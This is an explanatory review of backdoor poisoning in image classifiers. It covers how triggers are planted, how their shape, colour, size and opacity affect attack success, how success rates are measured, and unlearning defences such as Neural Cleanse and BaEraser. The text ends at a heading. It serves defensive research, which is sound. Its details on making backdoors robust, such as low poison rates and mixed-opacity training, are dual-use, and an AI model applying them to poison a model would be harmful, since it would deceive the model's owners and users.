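# Removing trojan backdoors from image classifiers by unlearning, and how the trigger's shape and colour affect removal

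## What a backdoor is and what it means to remove one

An image classifier is a program, in practice a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that the network acquires during training. The network works as its owner expects on ordinary pictures, but when a picture carries a particular mark or alteration, called the trigger, it returns a label that an attacker chose in advance, called the target class. Removing the backdoor means changing the trained network so that the trigger no longer has this effect while ordinary pictures still get the right labels. One family of methods does this by unlearning, a term from data privacy research. The defender alters the trained network so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain images.

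### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the basic method. The attacker picks some training images at random, stamps the trigger on copies of them, and gives the copies the target label. The network is then trained as usual, with no change to its design. On handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger, the poisoned networks returned the attacker's digit for more than 99.9% of triggered images. Their error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on clean data, so an owner who tested only on clean digits would not have noticed the backdoor. The same team poisoned a street-sign detector with a yellow square as the trigger, then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office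 and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The poison rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger and the false label, and it can be very low. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. Four of the attacks succeeded almost every time at a poison rate of 0.5%, or 250 images.

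Why so few suffice is easier to see from the quantity that training minimises. Write $f_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the stated label. With clean images $D_c$ and poisoned images $D_b$, Li and colleagues split the training loss in two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_c}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_b}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)]$$

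Ordinary training drives down both parts, and the poisoned part is much the easier. Cats come in many poses and colours, whereas a fixed trigger looks the same every time and always goes with the same label. In a test of nine attacks at a poison rate of 10%, Li and colleagues found that for six of them the loss on poisoned images was close to zero after two passes through the data, long before the loss on clean images had settled. (Some attacks, known as clean-label attacks, leave the labels correct. The recipe above falsifies them.)

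Of the many kinds of trigger, three recur in work on removal: lines, tiles and colour changes. A line trigger might be a thin dark stroke across the top of the picture. A tile is a small block in a fixed place. *Illuminating the Black Box* (Hoang, 2025) used a white square of four by four pixels in the bottom right corner of CIFAR-10 images, covering 16 of their 1,024 pixels. A colour trigger changes the whole picture, for instance by giving it a faint green cast. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, classes triggers as local or global according to whether they change part of the picture or all of it, and counts colour triggers as global. A defender can in principle find a line or tile and cut it out, but not a colour cast, because it covers the whole picture. Experiments are needed to show whether such differences in appearance also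 make a backdoor harder to unlearn.

### Three ways to unlearn

Unlearning methods divide the data into a forget set, whose influence the defender wants to remove, and a retain set, whose influence should stay. For a backdoor, the forget set $D_f$ consists of triggered images that the defender has found or made. The retain set $D_r$ is the rest of the training data, or sometimes a smaller sample that someone has checked.

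Retraining is the most direct method. The defender throws the weights away and trains a new network on the retain set alone:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)]$$

If the retain set is clean, retraining from scratch on it produces a network that was never trained on poisoned images. For a large model, the owner may not be able to afford this retraining.

Relabelling starts from the poisoned weights and continues training on triggered images $x^t$ that now carry their correct labels $y$:

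$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{relabel}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)] + \mathbb{E}_{(x^t,y)\sim D_f}[\ell(f_\theta(x^t),y)]$$

The part on $D_f$ breaks the link between trigger and target class, and the part on $D_r$ protects ordinary accuracy. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) describes relabelling for a defender who has already recovered the trigger and can stamp it on clean images whose labels are known. Relabelling is harder for a defender who has only the attacker's images, because the attacker overwrote the true labels and someone has to supply them again.

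Gradient ascent needs no correct labels. It keeps the attacker's label $y^*$ on the forget set and raises the loss there, the reverse of ordinary training, while ordinary training goes on over the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ascent}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)] - \mathbb{E}_{(x^t,y^*)\sim D_f}[\ell(f_\theta(x^t),y^*)]$$

Li and colleagues used this objective for image classifiers in 2021, and Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) give the same one for text classifiers in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*. Its two parts are hard to balance because cross-entropy has no upper limit. When the probability of the target class falls from 50% to 1%, the loss rises from about 0.7 to 4.6. At 0.01% it is 9.2, and it can keep rising after further increases have stopped being useful. The ascent can then outweigh the ordinary training and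 ruin the network. To prevent this, Hoang gave the ascent a small weight, which grew from 0.05 to 0.20 over fifteen passes through the data, and added a penalty $\beta\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$ on movement away from the poisoned weights $\theta_0$. Three more passes on clean images then repaired some of the damage.

Relabelling trains the model to give the correct class for each triggered image. Gradient ascent only trains it away from the attacker's target class, so it can cause trigger shifting, where the trigger makes the model assign images to a different wrong class.

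### How this differs from deleting private data

Much of the research on unlearning grew out of privacy law. When someone asks a company to delete her data, the company wants a model that nobody can tell apart from one trained without that data. Retraining without the data to be deleted, called the forget set, achieves this exactly, so the research problem is to get the same result with less computation. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* that manipulated data need separate treatment, which they named corrective unlearning.

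Removing a backdoor differs from deleting private data partly in its aim. The defender wants the network to classify unseen images correctly even when they carry the trigger, so Goel and colleagues measure the unlearned model's accuracy on such images. Some privacy methods instead push the model's output on the forget set towards equal probabilities for every class. That may be a reasonable way to forget a person's photographs, but it doesn't help a defender who needs the model to classify a cat with a white square in the corner as a cat. The expected effect on performance also differs, because deleting accurate private data usually makes a model a little worse, while removing the effect of false data should make it better, at least on the images that the false data affected.

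The other part is that the defender rarely has all the poison. Goel and colleagues suppose that the developer checks a random sample of a large dataset and so finds a representative fraction of the bad images. This fraction is the discovery rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{|D_f|}{|D_m|}$$

Here $D_m$ is the full set of manipulated images. Whenever $\alpha$ is below 1, the remaining manipulated images are in what the developer takes to be the retain set. Hoang's attack, for example, poisoned 1,500 of 50,000 training images. If the developer found 1,000 of them and retrained on everything else, the other 500 would make up about 1% of the data. In Li and colleagues' test, most of the attacks worked almost every time at half that rate, so the retrained network may well have the same backdoor. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also argues that plain retraining is not the gold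 standard in this setting.

Relabelling and gradient ascent have the same problem if they use the leftover training data as the retain set, because one part of the loss then reinforces the backdoor while the other part removes it. A small retain set checked image by image avoids this conflict but provides less data for preserving the network's ordinary accuracy.

### What an attack success rate can show

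Researchers mostly judge removal by two numbers. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test images without a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Even a perfect removal would not necessarily bring the ASR to zero, because a network that was never poisoned also mistakes some images for the target class. This baseline ASR depends heavily on which images are in the test.

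Take ten classes with 1,000 test images each, a clean accuracy of 91%, and a trigger that has no effect on an unpoisoned network. If the 9% of errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each wrong class receives 1%. Leave the target-class images out of the test, and 90 of the remaining 9,000 land on the target class, an ASR of 1%. Now put them back. The network labels 910 of them correctly, and each correct label counts as a "success" for the attack, so the total is 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%. In general, for $K$ classes and clean accuracy $a$:

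$$\text{floor without target-class images} = \frac{1-a}{K-1}, \qquad \text{floor with them} = \frac{1}{K}$$

Published definitions of attack success rate (ASR) differ on whether to count images whose true class is the target. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) and *Partial train and isolate, mitigate backdoor attack* (2024) both exclude them. *DHBE* (2023) counts only non-target images that the model classified correctly before the trigger was added, which brings the floor, the ASR of a model with no backdoor, close to zero. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, defines ASR as backdoor activations divided by triggered inputs, with no exclusions. It also found that clean accuracy was reported for only about 48% of the defences at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences. Without clean accuracy, a reader cannot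 work out the floor for a test that excludes the target class.

Sometimes you can tell from the reported ASR whether the test set included images of the target class. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad et al.) reports that unpoisoned networks given triggered images had an ASR of roughly 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. These figures are about $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, as expected if the test set included target-class images. The two CIFAR-10 networks had clean accuracies of 79% and 88%, so without those images their ASR should have been nearer 2.3% and 1.3%, assuming errors were spread evenly over the other nine classes.

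Hoang's result is harder to interpret. Unlearning reduced the ASR from 96.51% to 5.52%, which Hoang calls "well below random baseline (10%)", but Hoang does not state whether the test included triggered images of airplanes, the target class. If it did, the network recognised at most 55% of them, against a clean accuracy of 82% over all classes, and the low ASR is a sign of harm to the airplane class. If it did not, a network of that accuracy with no backdoor would score about 2%, and 5.52% is nearly three times as high. In neither case was the removal clean. An ASR means little unless the test set is known, and one well below the score expected without a backdoor is a reason to check the target class for damage. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) shows a simple way to check, reporting accuracy on clean images of the target class separately.

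The formulas give only a rough floor, because real errors are not spread evenly across classes (a network confuses cats with dogs far more often than with ships) and a trigger can hide or distort part of the picture even for a network with no backdoor. In *BadNets*, a sign detector trained without poisoned data averaged 90% on clean signs and 82% on signs with the yellow square. The same eight-point drop in the ten-class example would raise the floor from 1% to about 1.9%. It is safer to train an unpoisoned network and measure its ASR directly.

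A third measure, which Wu and colleagues call robust accuracy, is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. At an ASR of 1%, a network with a robust accuracy of 91% ignores the trigger, but one with a robust accuracy of 40% still makes many errors because of it. Wu and colleagues state that ASR and robust accuracy can never add up to more than 1. This holds only if the test excludes images from the target class, since a triggered image from that class would count towards both measures if labelled correctly. They use the gap between the sum and 1 to measure how much a defence failed to recover, and find the largest gaps on Tiny ImageNet. Some of that gap is unrelated to backdoors, since one of their networks, trained without any poison, classifies only 58% of clean Tiny ImageNet images correctly.

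Residual behaviour is any effect of the poisoning or the removal that remains in the model after unlearning. The trigger may still produce the target class on some images, or it may produce a different wrong class. An alternative trigger that the defender never trained against may activate the same backdoor. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) points out that traces of the backdoor may persist in the network's internal activity even when the ASR is close to zero. The removal may also lower clean accuracy on all classes, a danger that *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) attributes to gradient ascent that overshoots. Or the damage may fall mainly on the target class, so that the network seldom gives that label even to images that belong to that class.

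## How a trigger's shape, colour, size and position change the backdoor

What a network learned from the trigger determines what unlearning has to remove. Researchers study this in two ways. Some train a separate network on each version of a trigger and compare the ASRs, which shows how easily a network learns each version. Others train one network and alter the trigger at test time, which shows how closely an image has to match the original trigger. The results can seem to conflict, because an attacker's choice of corner may make no difference to how well a network learns the trigger, but moving the trigger by three pixels after training can disable it.

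### Training a network on each version of a trigger

*A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (Abad and colleagues, 2023) covers size, position, colour and poison rate together. The triggers were black, white or green squares with sides of 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width, placed in one of the four corners or the middle. Poison rates ran from 0.5% to 2%. The team tested four standard network designs (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) on three datasets (the handwritten digits of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet), and repeated every setting five times. By the team's count, this produced 11,120 poisoned networks, including some with whole-image triggers. They started with networks already trained on a large photo collection and retrained mainly the last layers, a common shortcut that makes a backdoor harder to plant.

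Size had the largest effect. With a black square in the bottom right corner and a poison rate of 1%, ResNet's ASR rose from 40% to more than 90% when the square grew from 6% to 8% of the image's width. With the square in the top right, GoogLeNet's ASR rose from around 10%, which may just be the floor, to more than 80%. The poison rate had little effect once the square was large.

All of these squares are small, though. On a CIFAR-10 image at its original 32 by 32 pixels, 8% of the width is about two and a half pixels, less than the four-pixel tile in Hoang's experiment. The finding may therefore reflect the size at which a trigger becomes big enough to learn. Two studies of other tasks suggest that a bigger trigger isn't always more effective. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) studies networks that sort images into groups without labels. A clean model had an accuracy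 of 89.0%. Accuracy on triggered images fell to 82.9% with a 40-by-40-pixel trigger, 73.3% with a 50-by-50-pixel one and 79.4% with a 60-by-60-pixel one. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) studies networks that label every pixel of a scene. Its attacks on objects were generally most effective when the trigger was an eighth as wide as the target object.

The best position depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Abad's team found that small squares worked about equally well in any corner and poorly in the middle. On TinyImageNet, the corners mostly failed and the middle worked. The team suggests this is because the subjects of TinyImageNet photographs are often off-centre, but that does not really explain why the corners did so badly. With 8% squares, position stopped mattering on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also mattered little in *Poisoning the Pixels*, where the ASR was 93.5% with the trigger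 at the centre of the target object, 92.8% at a random spot on it and 90.2% outside it.

Colour mattered in some cases, but no colour was best in all of them. Black squares in the corners of MNIST images did little, because the corners are already black. In the corners of TinyImageNet images, where most triggers failed, a large green square reached an ASR of up to 40%. For GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10, with the smallest square and a poison rate of 0.5%, Abad and colleagues report that changing the square from black to white raised the ASR from 10% to almost 90%. But the two plots they compare also differ in position, with the black square at the top right and the white one at the bottom left. They say white also did better when both squares were at the top right, though they give no figure, so colour probably accounts for most of the gap.

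*Color Matters* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled test of colour. It used federated learning, in which several parties train one shared model without pooling their data, and two of the ten parties were malicious. The model classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and the triggers were black or white face masks and sunglasses. When the attack aimed to turn black hair into "blond", white masks reached an ASR of 91.7% and black masks 84.7%. When it aimed to turn blond hair into "black", black masks reached 99.9% and white masks 91.3%. Sunglasses showed the same pattern, with gaps of 6.2 and 3.6 points, as did four further comparisons with a defence running.

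All eight results point the same way, which is good evidence that a colour close to the target class helps, but some of the individual gaps are uncertain. The 84.7% for black masks has a standard deviation of 11.1 points, and with the defence on, the same trigger averaged 71.8% with a standard deviation of 35.5 points. The tables also include no unpoisoned network, so they can't rule out that a white mask makes any hair-colour model slightly more likely to return "blond". Part of the gap might therefore be unrelated to the backdoor.

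In *BadDet+* (2026), by contrast, the trigger's colour made little difference. The experiments used object detectors, which locate and label the things in a scene. The usual trigger was a blue square, but green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares gave very similar ASRs, and blue was often slightly the worst. Red and yellow squares worked as well as the rest even though they tend to blend in with the traffic signs in one of the datasets. Blending in is a smaller disadvantage, though, than being a black square on a black background, which changes no pixels.

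None of these experiments compared a line-shaped trigger with a tile-shaped one. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, came closer by comparing a black square with a faint sine wave that adds vertical stripes to the whole image. They replaced 10% of the target class's images with poisoned ones, which is about 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 network, the sine wave reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 90% and the square 74%. On a set of flower photographs, the square did better, with 75% against 24% for the sine wave. Placing the square at random in each image lowered its ASR to 61% on CIFAR-10 and 64% on the flowers, so a network can learn a trigger whose position varies, but less readily than a fixed one.

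### Changing the trigger after training

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained a VGG-19 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 images with a black and grey square of three by three pixels, then moved the square on the test images. A shift of two or three pixels cut the ASR from 100% to below 50%. These shifts are less than a tenth of the image's width, but they are large relative to the trigger. A sideways shift of two pixels leaves only a third of the square overlapping its old position, and a shift of three pixels leaves no overlap.

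The team tested the effect of appearance by keeping the square in the same place and changing the brightness of its grey pixels, originally 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Darker values made the ASR fall sharply, but brighter values did not lower it. The team did not try other shapes, and wrote that the exact relation between appearance and success was hard to describe from such a simple experiment.

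Because of this sensitivity, altering every image before the network classifies it could be a simple defence. Flipping images left to right cut the square's ASR to about 1% on both networks, but did nothing against another attack whose symmetrical trigger looked the same after the flip. The sensitivity also depends on how the attacker trains the network. In a short follow-up, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images during training, and the square then kept an ASR of 100% after the same alterations. This version of the attack also worked on printed pictures that the team photographed from different distances, where the ordinary version failed.

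A backdoor learned from a weak trigger generally also works with stronger ones, but a backdoor learned from a strong trigger often fails with weaker ones. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found this by testing seven attacks with thirteen kinds of trigger, including photo filters, and varying one property of each, such as opacity, size or degree of distortion, while holding the others fixed. The brightness test of 2020 fits this pattern. The finding corrects the impression left by that year's work that any mismatch between the training trigger and the test trigger weakens an attack.

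In their CIFAR-10 results for a square patch, training with a patch opacity of 0.3 gave an ASR of 100% when the test patch was fully opaque. Training with a fully opaque patch gave an ASR of 99.98% at full opacity, but this fell to 84% at 0.6, 46% at 0.5 and 10% at 0.3. A training patch with an opacity of 0.2 was too faint for the network to learn well, and the ASR didn't exceed 26% at any test opacity. Attackers can overcome the weakness of strong triggers by mixing opacities during training. With training patches at opacities of 1.0 and 0.1, the lowest ASR at any test opacity was 93%, compared with 11% for the best single training opacity.

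Changing the trigger's size had less regular effects. On face images of 128 by 128 pixels, a backdoor learned from a bomb-shaped patch 10 pixels wide had an ASR of 98.6% when the test patch was 16 pixels wide, but only 40% at 18 pixels and 29% at 24. Lin and colleagues attribute such failures to the small overlap between patches of different sizes. A cartoon-character patch used in the same way kept working at every larger size. Enlarging a patch changes where its edges and details fall, so a larger patch is less clearly a stronger version of the same trigger than a more opaque one is.

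On this evidence, a changed trigger has to match the original in something about the network's response, but it need not look the same. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reaches this conclusion more generally. Most ordinary triggers lose ASR when they change at test time, and the variants that still work are those that produce similar internal features, whether or not their pixels are similar.

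### A line, a tile and a colour shift on one image

Suppose someone wants to know whether a line, a tile or a colour shift makes the most stubborn backdoor, and tries one of each. A small calculation shows why the result would be hard to interpret. Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three channels (red, green and blue) and values from 0 to 1. If a trigger changes $n$ pixels by an amount $s$ in each of $c$ channels, the Euclidean size of the change is

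$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = s\sqrt{nc}$$

In this example, the line fills one row and the tile measures four by four pixels, and both change all three channels by 0.5. The colour shift adds 0.1 to the red channel of every pixel.

| Trigger | Pixels changed | Change per value | Euclidean size | Sum of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 32 | 0.5 in three channels | 4.9 | 48 |
| Tile | 16 | 0.5 in three channels | 3.5 | 24 |
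| Red shift | 1,024 | 0.1 in one channel | 3.2 | 102.4 |

The line is the strongest trigger and the red shift the weakest by Euclidean size, but the red shift is the strongest if the changes are simply added up, at more than four times the tile. The line also covers twice the area of the tile and reaches from one edge of the image to the other. If the line proved harder to unlearn, this experiment could not show whether the cause was its shape, area, strength or spread.

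Some of these differences are easy to remove. A block of four by eight pixels has the same area as the line, and at the same change of 0.5 it has the same Euclidean size, so comparing the two comes close to testing shape alone. The colour shift is harder to match. Raising it from 0.1 to about 0.15 gives it the Euclidean size of the line, but it still covers 32 times the area at less than a third of the strength per value. No setting makes a whole-image trigger match a local one in area, strength per value and total size at once. The experimenter has to choose which to hold fixed or, better, repeat the comparison with a different property fixed each time.

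Many real triggers replace pixels instead of adding to them, so the size of the change depends on the trigger's colour and on the pixels it covers, which vary with its position. A white four-by-four tile has a Euclidean size of 6.9 on a black background but only 0.7 where the image already has a value of 0.9. The extreme case is a black square in the corner of an MNIST digit, where the background is already black. Its Euclidean size is close to zero, so any apparent effect of its colour is equally an effect of its strength.

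The same problem affects the published comparisons. Abad and colleagues doubled the side of a square from 4% to 8%, which quadrupled its area and doubled its Euclidean size. They list shape and opacity among the properties they did not vary. Truong and colleagues compared a fully opaque square covering a small part of the picture with a sine wave at 10% opacity covering all of it. Either pattern might have performed better than the other at a different opacity. Lin and colleagues avoid much of this problem by changing one setting at a time, but only within each kind of trigger. Their settings are not comparable across kinds, since an opacity of 0.5 for a patch is not equivalent to half strength for a photo filter.

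### Competing expectations for removal

These experiments mostly concern planting and activating backdoors, so what they imply for removal is largely hypothesis.

One might expect local triggers to be easier to remove. A tile is an unusual object in a fixed place, so the network may detect it with a few internal units that do little else. Training could then suppress those units with little effect on ordinary accuracy. But the network needs colour to tell a frog from a deer. If a green cast activates the backdoor through the same features that detect green grass, unlearning it may reduce ordinary accuracy, or ordinary training may preserve the backdoor.

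The opposite expectation is also reasonable. A colour shift has no location, so a defender who relabels triggered images cannot put it in the wrong place. A reconstructed tile that is three pixels off might leave much of the original backdoor intact, if unlearning is as sensitive to position as activation was in the 2020 experiment. Models may also learn faint triggers spread over the whole image less firmly. Abad and colleagues tested two such triggers, a slight warping of the image and a nearly invisible perturbation, and reached best ASRs of 59% and 90%, against 99% for a square. Brief retraining alone then cut both sharply. The square's backdoor almost disappeared only when the team combined retraining with switching off up to 90% of the units they were pruning. But the square started out stronger, and neither of the other triggers was a colour shift.

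A trigger's appearance may also matter mainly through its strength. Truong and colleagues retrained their poisoned networks on a small clean dataset, and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 the ASR fell to between 4% and 6% for every trigger they tried, whether local or global. But when they raised the opacity of the whole-image patterns, some survived retraining. A highly opaque pattern over the whole image changes it far more, measured by Euclidean distance, than any small tile does, so these triggers could have survived because they covered the whole image or simply because the change was large.

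These hypotheses predict different results once the triggers are matched. If local patterns are easier to isolate, removing a tile should reduce clean accuracy less than removing a colour shift of the same Euclidean size and starting attack success rate (ASR). If removal depends on strength instead, that difference should mostly disappear. Direct measurements of removal, such as those on patch, checkerboard and frequency triggers or on colour filters, can help distinguish the hypotheses only to the extent that the triggers were comparable before removal.

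## Reconstructing an unknown trigger and training it away

Relabelling and gradient ascent both need triggered images, which a defender who has downloaded a trained network may not have. The defender has the network and some clean, correctly labelled images, but doesn't know whether the trigger is a tile, a line or a colour cast. Between 2019 and 2022, three research teams each searched for an input change that makes the network give wrong answers, then trained the network until the change stopped working. Which triggers each search can find depends on the team's assumptions about them.

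### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats a backdoor as a shortcut between classes. Making an ordinary network label every picture "stop sign" takes a large change to each picture, but if "stop sign" is the target class of a backdoor, a change no bigger than the trigger is enough. A class that requires a much smaller change than the others is therefore probably the target.

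To measure this, the team described a trigger in two parts. The mask $m$ holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the pattern $\Delta$ holds the trigger's colours. For the pixel at position $(i,j)$ and colour channel $c$, stamping the trigger on an image $x$ gives

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, 1 replaces it, and anything in between blends the two. For each class $y_t$ in turn, the method keeps the network's weights fixed and searches for the mask and pattern that solve

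$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x[\ell(f_\theta(x'),y_t)] + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first part falls as more stamped images receive the label $y_t$. The second is the sum of the mask values, so it penalises triggers that cover much of the image. Without this penalty, the search could paste a picture of the target class, such as a complete stop sign, over every image, and every class would appear to have a trigger. Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during the search so that the candidate trigger kept working on more than 99% of the clean images.

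The search produces one candidate per class, and an outlier test then looks for a mask that is unusually small. Write $s_k$ for the mask size of class $k$, and MAD for the median distance of these sizes from their own median. The anomaly index is

$$\frac{|s_k-\text{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

The method flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Suppose the median mask size is 60 pixels and the MAD is 8. A class with a 15-pixel mask then has an index of about 3.8, so the method flags it.

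The last step is relabelling. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the original training images, all clean, stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of them, kept the correct labels, and trained the network for one pass. (For PubFig, a small set of face photographs, they used all the training images.)

They tested six backdoored networks. In four of them, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, covering about 1% of the image. One of these classified MNIST digits, one classified the German traffic signs of GTSRB, and two recognised faces. The other two networks were face recognisers from the Trojan Attack, which designs a trigger to excite chosen units in the network. Their triggers, a square and a watermark, covered 7% of the image. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six networks and below 2 for their clean counterparts. On the YouTube Face network, which has 1,283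 classes, the method also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor.

| Network | Clean accuracy, before and after | ASR before | ASR after training on reconstructed trigger | ASR after training on true trigger | ASR after training on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5%, 97.7% | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| GTSRB | 96.5%, 92.9% | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| YouTube Face | 97.5%, 97.9% | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.1% |
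| PubFig | 95.7%, 97.4% | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% |
| Trojan Square | 70.8%, 79.2% | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Trojan Watermark | 71.4%, 78.8% | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The accuracies after training are for the reconstructed trigger. The last column is a control, with further training on clean images only. This barely weakened the backdoor in the first four networks, so the stamped images must have removed it there. In the two Trojan networks, training on clean images accounted for nearly all of the removal.

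That matters because the reconstructions for the Trojan networks were poor. Their masks were less than a sixth of the size of the real triggers, were in a different part of the picture and mostly activated different units. Almost any retraining might have worked on these two networks, so the results don't establish that relabelling works even with a bad copy of the trigger.

The two face networks with white squares are a better guide. The PubFig reconstruction had a mask size of 171, compared with 576 pixels for the attacker's square. Training on the reconstruction left an ASR of 6.1%, compared with 1.4% for the true trigger. On YouTube Face, the figures were 6.7% and zero. With 1,283 classes, a network without a backdoor should have an ASR of around 0.1% at most, so some of the backdoor remained. The largest loss of clean accuracy, 3.6 points on the traffic signs, probably had little to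 do with the trigger, since training on clean images alone lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

When Wang and colleagues gave every pixel of the square a random colour, the method still detected the backdoor in all four networks. Relabelling brought the ASR below 4.2%, and accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points. They also tried other shapes on the traffic signs, including a triangle and a checkerboard, but gave no figures and reported only that everything "worked as expected".

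Larger triggers caused more trouble. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, the outlier test failed once the white square grew beyond 14 by 14, or 19% of the image, because the mask reconstructed for the target class was then no smaller than those for the other classes. The detection limit was about 18% on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face. The team gave no ASR for large squares after unlearning.

A defender can skip the outlier test and train against the candidate triggers for all classes. Wang and colleagues did this with a traffic-sign network in which each of the 43 classes had its own trigger, so no mask stood out. The average ASR fell to 2.83%. They also tested a network with nine white squares, in different positions, as triggers for one target class. One round of reconstruction and training removed only one of the nine triggers, but three rounds brought the ASR of all nine below 5%.

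### BaEraser

Neural Cleanse returns a single trigger for each class, although a network may respond to many similar patterns. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning*, tried to recover the whole range. Their method, BaEraser, trains several small generator networks that turn random noise $z$ into triggers. For a candidate class $y_p$, generator $G_i$ minimises

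$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max\big(0,\;\varepsilon_i-p_\theta(y_p\mid x+G_i(z))\big)\big]-\eta\,H_i$$

Here $p_\theta(y_p\mid x+G_i(z))$ is the probability that the backdoored network gives to $y_p$ when the trigger is added to a clean image. The first part reaches zero once this probability is at least $\varepsilon_i$. Each generator has a different threshold between 0 and 1, so together they cover both weak and strong triggers. $H_i$ estimates how much the generator's output varies with the noise, and rewarding a high $H_i$ stops the generator from producing the same trigger every time. Liu and colleagues repeat the search for every class and keep only triggers whose ASR exceeds a set level.

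They then use gradient ascent instead of relabelling. With $x^t$ for an image carrying a recovered trigger and $y^*$ for the class it leads to, the loss is

$$\alpha\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)-\ell(f_\theta(x^t),y^*)\big]+\beta\sum_k\omega_k\,|\theta_k-\theta_{0,k}|$$

The bracketed term is the ascent objective from the first section. Like Hoang's penalty, the sum limits movement away from the poisoned weights $\theta_0$, but it penalizes changes to some weights more than others. The factor $\omega_k$ measures how strongly the loss on clean images responds to weight $k$, so the penalty is larger for weights that matter more to classifying clean images. The method recalculates $\omega_k$ at every step.

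Liu and colleagues tested three attacks with triggers of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 pixels, giving the defender a small set of clean images. On MNIST the average ASR fell from 99.7% to 0.9% and accuracy fell by less than one point. Results on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) were similar. On CIFAR-10 the ASR fell from 99.3% to 8.2%, but accuracy also fell, from 83.9% to 74.7%. On CIFAR-100 the ASR fell from 99.2% to 7.7% and accuracy from 54.8% to 48.3%. Both accuracy losses are larger than the "less than 5%" in the paper's introduction. The team left target-class images out of the test, so a CIFAR-10 network with 74.7% accuracy and no backdoor would have an ASR of about 2.8%. The measured 8.2% is higher than that, so the backdoor was much weaker but probably not gone.

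The results averaged for CIFAR-10 also differed by attack. Against BadNets, accuracy fell by about four points and the ASR ended between 5% and 8%. Against the Trojan Attack and a newer attack called IMC, accuracy fell by 10 to 14 points and the ASR ended between 6% and 13%. Adjusting the penalty improves either accuracy or the ASR only by worsening the other. For the Trojan Attack on CIFAR-10, the lightest penalty gave an ASR of 4.4% and an accuracy of 62.8%, and the heaviest gave 30.4% and 75.6%.

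The best evidence for the ascent step comes from comparing BaEraser with a fine-tuning method that recovers triggers in the same way. On CIFAR-10, that method left an average ASR of 45.5%, with slightly lower accuracy than BaEraser. Nearly all of the difference came from the Trojan Attack and IMC, since fine-tuning lowered the ASR to about 10% against BadNets. Liu and colleagues did not report accuracy on triggered images, so it is unclear how many of those images BaEraser assigned to another wrong class.

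"Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning" also argues that BaEraser unlearns larger triggers more easily because they form more distinctive features. The paper's own figures don't really support this. Across the twelve combinations of attack and dataset, the largest trigger ended with a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the smallest in six and a higher one in the other six.

### I-BAU

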